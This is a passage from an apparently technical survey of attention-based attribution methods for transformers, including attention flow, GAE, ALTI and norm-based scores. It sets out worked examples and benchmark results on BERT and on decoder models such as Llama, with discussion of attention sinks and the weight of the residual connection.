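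| Position 2 | 0.3 | min(0.3, 0.05) = 0.05 | min(0.3, 0.9) = 0.3 | min(0.3, 0.05) = 0.05 |
| Position 3 | 0.1 | min(0.1, 0.15) = 0.1 | min(0.1, 0.15) = 0.1 | min(0.1, 0.7) = 0.1 |
| Maximum flow | | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The scores (0.75, 0.5, 0.25) add up to 1.5 because each token has a separate calculation that can use the full 0.6. Rollout's scores (0.51, 0.345, 0.145) rank the tokens in the same order. In deeper models, paths share edges, so adding up each path's narrowest edge would overfill some edges, and the full algorithm is necessary.

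Rollout is itself a valid flow, since it sends one unit out of the output position without exceeding any edge's capacity. A token's attention flow is therefore at least its rollout share and at most 1. If attention is uniform and the model has at least four layers, every token's flow is exactly 1, because the flow can spread over all positions and gather again at any chosen token. So while rollout's rows converge with depth, flow scores can cluster at the maximum of 1. Abnar and Zuidema noticed a mild form of this in their six-layer model, where flow gave similar scores to a group of highly attended tokens.

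Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as order $d\,n^2$ for rollout, which is right for a single output position, and $d^2 n^4$ for flow. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, that is about 3 million steps for rollout and 10 trillion for flow. Doubling the length of the text multiplies flow's running time by 16.

Decoders need a correction here too, since early tokens have more paths to the output. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, require that every token get the same score when all edges have the same capacity. In a decoder with two or more layers, this means dividing the flow from token $m$ to the prediction of token $n$ by $n - m$. They also extended the graph to encoder-decoder models. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine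 Translation*, had already used attention flow in such models to study why translations sometimes drop a "not". They found no shortage of information about the negation reaching the decoder, and nothing in the flow that would help detect or fix the errors.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It lets the players join one by one, records how much each adds to the payoff on joining, and averages over all possible orders. With $n$ players and a payoff $v(S)$ for every group $S$, player $i$ receives:

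$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v\left(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\right) - v\left(P_i^{\pi}\right)\right]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the whole payoff, treats interchangeable players equally, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and makes a player's value in a sum of games equal the sum of their values in each game. Calculating it exactly usually requires evaluating $2^n$ groups, so a fast method that produced Shapley values would be valuable.

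Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow is such a method. In their game, the players are the tokens of one layer. The payoff of a group is the flow that gets through when only its members may pass it on, so the payoff of the full group is the total flow. Their proof has three steps:

- The algorithm computes the maximum flow once, for the whole graph, and not separately for each group.
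- Tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one removes its own outflow and leaves the others' unchanged.
- Each token therefore adds the same amount whenever it joins, and the average over all orders is simply its outflow.

Metzger and colleagues disputed the second step. Suppose a node gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens but receives a weight of only 0.5 from the layer above. Either token alone can carry a flow of 0.5, and the two together can carry no more. Whichever token is counted first therefore adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, although no edge connects them. Their true Shapley values would be 0.25 each, while a maximum-flow algorithm may well return 0.5 and 0.

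Computing the flow only once, as in the first step, avoids this competition but creates another problem. A graph has only one maximum flow value, but there can be many ways to achieve it. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, based their objection on this point: Shapley values are unique, so scores that depend on which solution the algorithm happens to find cannot be Shapley values. The objection already applies to the three-token example. Let one unit leave output position 1 and arrive at any of the three tokens. Each of these divisions is a maximum flow:

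| Maximum flow | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in rollout | 0.51 | 0.345 | 0.145 |
| Most for token 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Most for token 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Even the top-ranked token changes. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found the same in practice when they wrote each graph in two equivalent ways, one with all edges reversed. The two versions produced different scores for every sentence they tried.

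This objection does not apply to Abnar and Zuidema's original method, because it runs a separate calculation for each token and reports only the maximum value, which is unique. Metzger and colleagues do the same and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows. This makes the flows Shapley values, but only trivially, as Metzger and colleagues acknowledge. Any scores are Shapley values if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores. This is true even of rollout values, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue can never be Shapley values.

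Using the total flow as the payoff is another weakness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that the total does not measure whether a prediction is correct, but they take it to reflect the model's confidence. However, if the flow starts at a single output position, the total is 1 for every text, because each row of attention weights sums to 1. A fair division of that total therefore gives no information about how the model arrived at its answer.

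### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht changed both the capacities and the calculation. Let $A$ be the attention weights of a layer and $\nabla A$ the gradient of the model's output score with respect to each of them, meaning how fast the score rises as that weight increases. They tested three kinds of capacity, each averaged over the heads, where the plus sign means that negative values become zero:

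- **AF** uses the attention weights, $A$.
- **GF** uses the positive gradients, $(\nabla A)^+$.
- **AGF** uses the positive part of attention times gradient, $(A \odot \nabla A)^+$.

To obtain a single answer, they add a logarithmic barrier to the maximum-flow problem. For capacities $u_e$ and a small positive number $\mu$, they maximise:

$$\text{total flow} + \mu \sum_e \left[\log f_e + \log\left(u_e - f_e\right)\right]$$

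The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, so the solution stays away from both extremes. The barrier also makes the solution unique. In the three-token example, a very small barrier on the edges of the two layers gives about (0.55, 0.33, 0.11), fairly close to rollout's result. However, the proof that the results are Shapley values again defines a group's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows, so the claim remains trivial.

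They tested the method on BERT classifiers for film reviews (SST2 and IMDB), Yelp and Amazon reviews, and news topics. The table shows how much the probability of the predicted class dropped when they masked the highest-scoring tokens, averaged over masking rates from 10% to 90%. A larger drop is better.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
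| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| AF | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| GF | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| AGF | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.396 |

AGF came first on four of the five datasets, but its lead was wide only on IMDB. On AG News, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured a lead of 0.002 over DecompX. They attribute the weaker result on Yelp to slang and typing errors. When they masked the lowest-scoring tokens instead, AGF did the least damage on every dataset except Yelp. For a ten-word sentence, the flow methods took 2.3 seconds and rollout took 0.15 seconds.

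AF, which uses plain attention weights as capacities, did better than rollout on four datasets but was never close to the best method. It differs from the attention flow of 2020 in that its graph has no edges for the residual connection and flow starts from all output positions at once, although the classifier uses only one of them. In AGF, the gradients correct the second problem, because in the last layer they are zero for every position that the classifier does not use. Since the calculation is otherwise the same, most of AGF's advantage over AF must come from the gradients.

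### Why gradients make a map specific to one answer

The formula for rollout doesn't include an output score, so the map is the same for every answer. In an image classifier, rollout highlights the same regions for "cat" as for "dog". Attention flow with plain attention weights has the same limitation.

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on a chosen class. Their method combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, a procedure that starts with a relevance of 1 at the class score and passes it backwards through the network. At each step it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a layer with inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ji}$, it keeps only the positive products:

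$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{(x_j w_{ji})^+}{\sum_{k}(x_{k} w_{ki})^+}\,R_i$$

Relevance needs extra care at two operations in a transformer. At a residual addition, two large numbers of opposite sign can nearly cancel. If 101 and −100 add up to 1, for example, a relevance of 1 would split into 101 and −100. Attention multiplies the weights by the value vectors, so both would receive the full relevance and the total would double. In each case, Chefer and colleagues rescale the two parts so that the total stays the same.

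When the relevance has reached the attention weights of layer $l$, they multiply it by the gradient of the class score $y_t$, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. The layers then combine as in rollout, with later layers on the left:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac1H\sum_{h}\left(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot R^{(l,h)}\right)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}$$

The classification token's row gives the map. Because the method removes negative products, the map cannot show that a word counted against the chosen class.

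The relevance step requires a separate rule for every type of operation in the model. Later in the same year, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped it. The resulting method, known as GAE, uses the attention weight itself in place of its relevance:

$$G^{(l)} = \frac1H\sum_h\left(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot A^{(l,h)}\right)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + G^{(l)}R$$

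$R$ starts as the identity matrix, so after the last layer it equals the product of all the factors $I + G^{(l)}$. If an attention weight is 0.6 and the gradient of the "positive" score with respect to it is 0.5, the weight enters the map for "positive" as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If its gradient for "negative" is below zero, it enters the map for that class as zero.

GAE also covers models in which one kind of input attends to another, such as the words of a question and the patches of an image. It keeps a separate map for each pairing. Maps within one kind of input start as identity matrices, and maps between kinds start at zero because no information has passed between them yet. In an object detector with an encoder and a decoder, each row of the encoder-decoder map shows which image regions contributed to one detected object.

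GAE and AGF use the same numbers, but GAE multiplies them across layers and AGF uses them as capacities. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared AGF with the relevance-based method but not with GAE, so their results do not show whether maximum flow adds anything to gradient weighting.

### What the gradient brings back

The gradient has a simple form, which explains much of its value. Because the attention block's output $a_i$ is a weighted sum of transformed value vectors $f^h(x_j)$, the gradient with respect to one attention weight is a dot product:

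$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial \alpha^h_{i,j}} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_i}\cdot f^h(x_j)$$

Multiplying it by $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ gives a first-order estimate of how much the vector that token $j$ sent through head $h$ contributed to the score. This estimate is small when the vector has almost zero length, even if its attention weight is large, or when the head's output has little effect on the rest of the model. The gradient $\partial y_t/\partial a_i$ accounts for the normalisations, MLP blocks, attention layers and output layer that come after this attention block. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) points out that rollout leaves out all of this later processing.

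Several things are still missing:

- **The size of the residual connection.** The identity matrix enters with a fixed weight of 1 in every layer, and no gradient scales it.
- **What happened before the attention block.** The vector at position $j$ is a mixture made by earlier normalisations and MLP blocks as well as by attention. GAE can trace that mixture back to the input only through its earlier attention maps.
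- **Large changes.** A gradient describes a small change around the current input. If "superb" and "wonderful" are each enough for a positive verdict, both can have gradients close to zero.
- **The link between the weights.** The softmax makes each row sum to 1, so one weight can grow only if others shrink. The gradient treats each as free to move alone. If all tokens supplied the same vector, no shift of attention would change the output, yet all the gradients could be large.

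Setting negative gradients to zero loses information too. Cui and colleagues compared three versions of GAE on Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier that treats small patches of a picture as tokens. With absolute values, the map showed where the model attends but did not distinguish between classes. With both positive and negative gradients kept, it worked well on pictures of two animals, marking one as evidence for the chosen class and the other as evidence against it. On pictures of a single object, it often failed to cover the object. They attribute this to the model's 999 other classes, which all depend on the same region and together give the gradient no clear direction. Keeping only the positive gradients is therefore a practical compromise that gives a readable map for most pictures.

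### The 2026 critique of GAE

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, object to the multiplication itself. Once attention has been multiplied by its gradient, each entry is a contribution to the output and has the output's unit. Multiplying out three layers gives:

$$(I+G_3)(I+G_2)(I+G_1) = I + (G_1+G_2+G_3) + (G_3G_2+G_3G_1+G_2G_1) + G_3G_2G_1$$

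If the model predicts a length in metres, the first bracket after $I$ is in metres, the next in square metres and the last product in cubic metres, so adding them is meaningless. Rollout avoids this problem because plain attention weights have no unit, and AGF avoids it because a maximum flow only adds and compares capacities.

Their toy model has three layers of single-head attention with residual connections, and no value projections, normalisation or MLP blocks. The input is a classification token, which starts at zero, and two patches with vectors (0.01, 0.02) and (0.03, 0.01). The output, the sum of the classification token's two final entries, is 0.0955. In the classification token's row, the single-layer terms add to 0.0472 and 0.0496 for the two patches. All the products together add only 0.0010 and 0.0013.

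Cui and Fan then multiplied the input by 10,000. The single-layer terms grew in proportion, to about 470 and 500, but the products grew to 4.8 million and 8.6 million and dominated the map. Because the model is linear, its exact contributions are easy to calculate. The second patch contributes 18% more than the first (0.0516 against 0.0439) at any scale, but GAE gives a difference of 5% for the small input and 79% for the large one.

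In practice, the products rarely matter. On 5,000 ImageNet images, ViT's weighted attention values averaged 0.00002, and only 1,066 out of 2.3 billion reached 0.1. A map made by adding up the layers gave almost the same deletion curves as GAE. Cui and Fan conclude that GAE works because it is in effect a sum of each layer's contributions and the faulty terms are too small to have a noticeable effect.

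Rollout was meant to follow information through intermediate positions, so that "key" gets credit when a later layer picks it up at the position of "cabinets". Only the products do that, so if they are negligible, GAE credits "cabinets", much as a heat map of raw attention would, although with better weights. The finding applies most clearly to ViT. Cui and Fan also report mostly small values for LXMERT, which answers questions about images, and for the object detector DETR, where 1,025 of 26.5 billion values were at least 1. But in models of this kind, GAE rescales the rows of each self-attention map to sum to 1 before combining it with attention between the two inputs. This can make small values large again, and the rescaled maps no longer have a unit. None of the three models processes text alone.

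As a replacement, Cui and Fan propose Cumulative Asset Holdings (CAH). It builds on integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + s(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

These scores add up to the difference between the outputs for $x$ and $x'$, so they avoid the error of relying on a gradient at one point. CAH calculates them for the vectors entering each attention block and adds up each position's scores over all blocks. Cui and Fan compare the blocks to meetings where club members redistribute a fixed fortune until the classification token owns all of it. In this comparison, a patch's score is the sum of what it held before each meeting.

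They demonstrate CAH on example pictures and run no deletion tests because they consider them misleading. In their toy model, integrated gradients at the input, with a baseline of zero, give the patches' exact contributions, 0.0439 and 0.0516. Adding the later blocks changes these to 0.1064 and 0.1066, which almost erases the difference between the patches and makes CAH do worse than GAE on the small input. This happens because a position's vector contains information from other tokens after the first layer, and CAH credits all of it to the token that started there.

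## Value vectors and the real weight of the residual connection

Gradient weighting brings the value vectors into a map but leaves the residual connection at a fixed weight. Researchers can directly measure what both contribute by following the vectors that each layer adds together. In BERT, these measurements show that attention weights greatly overstate the contribution of a few tokens that supply almost nothing, and that rollout assigns other tokens more than twice their measured share of each update.

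### Scoring a source by the length of its term

An attention head's output is the sum $\sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, but a heat map shows only the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each source by the length of the whole term that it adds to the sum:

$$\left\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \right\rVert = \alpha_{i,j} \left\lVert f(x_j) \right\rVert$$

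Suppose a head gives most of its attention to [SEP], the separator token that BERT's input format places after each passage, and that the vector of [SEP] is very short:

| Source | Attention weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length of the term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 17% |
| "key" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | 62% |
| "cabinets" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 21% |

[SEP] has by far the largest attention weight, but "key" contributes almost four times as much as [SEP]. For a layer with several heads, the method adds a token's vectors across all heads before taking the length of the sum. The order matters because two heads can contribute opposite vectors from the same token, which cancel out.

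### What BERT collects from separator tokens

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

The lengths matter most for the special tokens, whose vectors tend to be shorter when their attention weights are higher. The rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for everything else. Leaving out the lengths therefore mostly adds noise to a map for ordinary words, but it produces a systematic error for [SEP].

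This result also helped explain why [SEP] receives very large attention weights in BERT even though changing those weights has little effect on the model's predictions. Clark and colleagues, who reported this in 2019, suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when nothing in the text is useful to it. The vector of [SEP] is short, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. Common words also contribute less in BERT, mainly because their vectors are shorter. The rarer a word was in the training data, the longer its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while rarity and attention weight had a correlation of only 0.06.

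In a second test, the researchers trained five German–English translation models and used the attention from English to German to match words. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score. A decoder reads one English word while it produces the next, so they tried matching the German word to each of the two. The table gives the error rates, in percent, compared with human alignments.

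| English word matched | Layers | Attention weights | Length of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word the decoder reads | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| The word the decoder reads | Average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| The word the decoder produces | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word the decoder produces | Average of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |

The lowest error rate, 25.0, falls between those of two standard alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). Finding the best layer normally requires the correct alignments. For the words the decoder reads, the layer with the longest terms was also the best one, but for the words it produces, the layer picked this way had an error rate of 83.0. Using the lengths gave cleaner alignments in both settings but did not reliably show which layer matters. The test also measures only whether the scores find the right translation, not whether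 they explain the model's choice of a word.

### Attention sinks in current decoders

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) groups BERT's [SEP] token with the attention sinks of current language models, such as the first token in a decoder, because both receive much more attention than their contribution justifies.

Sinks in decoders also have short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each model, the median length of the first token's value vector was between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical vector in the same head. Tokens at other positions can also become sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) gives an example from Llama-2-7B-Chat in which the first and eleventh tokens both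 have unusually large hidden states but much shorter key and value vectors than other tokens. In DeepSeek-14B, some tokens behave normally until layer 22 and then become sinks. Deleting only the first token's column from a map would leave these other sinks in place.

A simple inequality explains why such a head does so little. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

$$\left\lVert \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \right\rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} \left\lVert f(x_j) \right\rVert$$

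In the example with [SEP], the head's output can be at most 0.48 long, although two of its three source vectors have length 2. If all of the head's attention went to [SEP], the output would be only 0.1 long, and the residual connection would pass the token's old vector on almost unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes the same argument for diffusion language models, which do not produce text strictly from left to right.

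In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured the mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B. They projected each token's term onto the layer's attention output and scored the token by the projection's share of that output. On average, the first token received 70.8% of the attention but made only 14.2% of the contribution. In the smallest Llama model they tested, with about 1 billion parameters, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%.

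Rollout repeats this error in every layer. As a rough illustration, suppose that every later position in a 32-layer model gives the first token 70.8% of its attention. With the residual connection weighted at one half, each layer moves 35.4% of the remaining credit to the first token, and after 32 layers the other tokens have less than one millionth of the credit left. Replacing 70.8% with the measured contribution of 14.2% leaves them 9.5%, so the first token still gets over 90%. Accounting for the value vectors is therefore not enough as long as the weight of the residual connection stays at one half.

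Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, found this pattern in practice. Rollout maps of Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B looked nearly the same for different texts, with almost all the weight on a few unimportant tokens. The researchers then split rollout by how many attention layers a path passes through. These sinks were weakest on paths through one attention layer and grew stronger on paths through more.

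They also trained an image classifier to recognise which text a map belonged to, using maps from Llama and Gemma models, and tested it on maps from Qwen2-1.5B. It correctly identified the text for 27.9% of rollout maps, 18.5% of norm-based maps and 22.6% of maps from ALTI, a method described below. For the part of rollout with exactly three passes, it was correct 76.5% of the time. Maps score higher on this test when they look alike across models, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. But the results give no sign that adding the value vectors makes a map of this decoder more specific to its text.

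A sink can affect the output even though its value vector is short. When Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of its value vector, the first token still ranked highest more often than any other type of source in about 60% of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B and 51% of those of Gemma-7B. The first token's value vector also tends to point slightly away from those of the other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, and when they shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They conclude that the sink partly cancels what a head picks up from the many tokens to which it gives small weights. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) likewise finds structure in the small value vectors of sinks in models that process several kinds of input.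 *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. A map should therefore measure a sink's contribution instead of deleting the sink.

Some newer designs reduce the need for sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a gate on the attention output that lets a head output nothing, so the head no longer needs a token to hold unused weight. A map of such a model would have to include the gate, because a head whose gate is almost closed contributes little regardless of its attention weights.

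### Measuring the residual connection

In their 2021 work, Kobayashi and colleagues tested rollout's half-and-half assumption by splitting the vector at position $i$ into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself:

$$c_i = \sum_{j\ne i}\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j), \qquad s_i = x_i + \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,i} f^h(x_i)$$

The second part includes the residual connection and whatever attention the token gives to itself. The mixing ratio is the share of the first part, measured by length:

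$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert s_i \rVert}$$

If the other tokens supply a vector of length 1 and the token's own part has length 4, the mixing ratio is 20%. To include layer normalisation, the researchers apply its scaling to both parts before measuring them. The table shows how the ratio, in percent, changes as the calculation includes more of the attention block. The ranges cover individual tokens in individual layers.

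| What the calculation includes | BERT-base, mean | BERT-base, range | RoBERTa-base, mean | RoBERTa-base, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 45.0–100 | 95.8 | 3.8–100 |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2 | 4.9–100 | 84.4 | 13.8–100 |
| Attention weights and a residual share of one half (rollout) | 48.6 | 22.5–50.0 | 47.9 | 1.9–50.0 |
| Attention weights, value vectors and the measured residual | 22.3 | 2.0–65.7 | 19.6 | 1.8–69.9 |
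| The same with layer normalisation | 18.8 | 1.3–61.3 | 16.2 | 1.5–73.4 |

Rollout's figure for BERT-base is 2.6 times the previous figure. It also caps the ratio at 50%, but the true ratio reaches 61% for some tokens and varies too widely for any fixed share to fit.

Attention contributes little for two reasons. In BERT-base, the value and output projections shorten a typical vector to about 0.88 times its original length, and the heads place much of their weight on tokens with especially short vectors. In small models, the projections lengthen vectors instead, by a factor of 1.86 in BERT-tiny. The mixing ratio is therefore higher in BERT-tiny (37%) than in BERT-large (15%).

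Both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base mix less in later layers than in earlier ones. The main exception in BERT-base is the masked token, which the model has to predict from context. In the middle and later layers, its mixing ratio was 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% overall.

The difference between one half and 18.8% grows quickly with depth. If attention is uniform and has a share of $\lambda$ in every layer, any two rows of the rollout differ by $(1-\lambda)^L$ after $L$ layers:

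| Share given to attention | After 1 layer | After 6 layers | After 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |
| 18.8% | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

After 12 layers, the rows are more than 300 times as far apart with the lower share. This is only an illustration, because BERT's attention isn't uniform and its mixing ratio varies between layers. The difference may help explain why Brunner and colleagues could still identify most tokens in BERT's last layer.

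### The residual connection in decoders

In a pre-norm decoder, the running sum on the residual path grows with depth, so attention's share can shrink. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the length of each attention output with that of the running sum in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school-level maths problems. The ratio stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The model could have offset the growth of the sum by learning larger weights in later layers, but most training methods penalise large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) gives the same explanation for the weak influence of later layers.

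Csordás and colleagues also skipped single layers at the earlier positions of a text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. Layers in the second half mostly refine the prediction at their own position and pass little information to other tokens. Rollout gives attention the same share in every layer, so it overstates mixing between tokens most in the second half. This helps explain why measured shares worked so much better than a fixed share of one half for Herasimchyk and colleagues.

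In the first half of the model, the attention output often pointed partly against the vector on the residual path, so it erased some of the information there. A ratio of lengths cannot show this, because a vector that erases information can be as long as one that adds it.

### When long vectors cancel each other

The same weakness affects norm-based scores for single tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine between a token's transformed value vector and the layer's attention output is about 0.01. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. An average near 0 allows long vectors to cancel substantially.

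Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, addressed this with ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It splits the output $y_i$ of the attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalisation, into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ per source token. It then scores each source by how close its vector is to the whole output:

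$$d_{i,j} = \left\lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \right\rVert_1, \qquad c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,j}\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,k}\right)}$$

The subscript 1 stands for the Manhattan length, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ordinary length squares the entries first, so the few dimensions with extremely large values in these models would dominate it. A source gets a score of zero if its vector is farther from the output than the output is from zero. ALTI then multiplies all the layers' matrices as rollout does, but doesn't first average them with the identity matrix, because the token's own vector already includes the measured residual.

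Cunningham and Muça Cirone use direction in another way. Their contribution weight projects each term onto the attention output $a_i$. For a single head, it is:

$$\frac{\left\langle a_i,\; \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\right\rangle}{\lVert a_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{i,j}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert a_i \rVert}\,\cos\left(a_i, f(x_j)\right)$$

These weights add up to 1, but a single weight can be negative or greater than 1. A small example shows how far the three methods can disagree. Suppose that three sources supply the vectors below, which add up to (1, 1):

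| Source | Vector | Share by length | ALTI | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 50% | 0% | 150% |
| B | (−2, 0) | 33% | 0% | −100% |
| C | (0, 1) | 17% | 100% | 50% |

Scoring by length gives B a third of the credit without showing that it cancels most of A. ALTI gives all the credit to C, whose vector is at a distance of 1 from the output. A and B get none because their distances, 3 and 4, exceed the limit of 2. Giving A no credit is hard to defend, because without A the output would be (−2, 1). The contribution weights show that A pushes the output forward and B pulls it back. Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticise ALTI for hiding this difference and for lacking a principled way to turn distances into shares.

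### ALTI's tests on BERT

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), Yelp reviews and a task in which BERT chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They measured comprehensiveness by deleting up to half of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaging the drop in the probability of the predicted class, so a larger average drop is better. The methods in the first four rows of the table all multiply matrices across layers but differ in how they score tokens within a layer.

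| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights and a residual share of one half (rollout) | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual and normalisation | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.273 |
| Distance to the output, ordinary length | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.212 | 0.374 |
| Distance to the output, Manhattan length (ALTI) | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |
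| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |

Replacing attention weights with vector lengths corrects for both the value vectors and the residual connection. It more than doubled the score on the verb task but made almost no difference on Yelp. The method in the next row changes only how the same vectors are scored, yet it brought a larger gain on all three sets of reviews. The choice between the two kinds of length mattered less. The paper also gives a lower figure for ALTI on Yelp, 0.221, which is still well ahead of rollout and integrated gradients.

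ALTI also did better than rollout when the researchers kept only the top-ranked tokens. The probability fell by 0.02 to 0.09 on average with ALTI, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 with rollout. The researchers repeated the SST-2 test with ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and ALTI's rankings agreed more closely across the ten models than the gradient methods' rankings did.

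All these results come from BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which are encoders from 2018 and 2019. Both measures rely on deleting words. ALTI also stops at the final vector, so, like rollout, it gives the same map for every possible answer.

### Direction in decoders

More recently, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found evidence for the importance of direction in four decoders with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). They ranked the tokens in each layer, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked ones to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Attention weights gave the least faithful ranking. Multiplying them by vector length helped, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in the contributions of all tokens after the first. Including length raised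 this to 58%, while including direction instead raised it to 83%.

The main tests left the sinks in place. When the researchers allowed the sinks to be removed, removing tokens in order of attention weight took them out first, and the models broke down immediately. The tests covered only scores within single layers, so they don't show whether multiplying contribution weights across layers would give a faithful map of the whole model. They also didn't include ALTI.

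Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, adapted ALTI to pre-norm decoders and extended it to explain the score of a single candidate word. Their method, ALTI-Logit, calculates how much each position's vector adds to that score in each layer, then uses ALTI's map of the layers below to divide that amount among the input tokens. If two positions add 10 and 4 points to a word's score, and an input token makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, the token gets 5 + 1 = 6 points. Subtracting each token's points for "have" from its points for "has" shows which tokens made the model prefer the singular. The method divides up only what attention adds to the score and leaves out what the MLP blocks add.

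The researchers tested ALTI-Logit on sentences in which a known word determines the right continuation. For example, in "A report about the Impressionists has", the verb depends on "report". Across versions of GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM with up to 1.5 billion parameters, ALTI-Logit ranked the decisive word higher than gradient methods and word removal did. A simpler version, which credits each position's whole vector to the token there, did about as well overall. Tracing the mixture back through the layers helped mainly when the decisive word was far from the prediction, as in many of the subject–verb sentences. However, the test can penalise a faithful map if the model got the answer without relying on the word that the grammar rule depends on.

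## Layer normalisation

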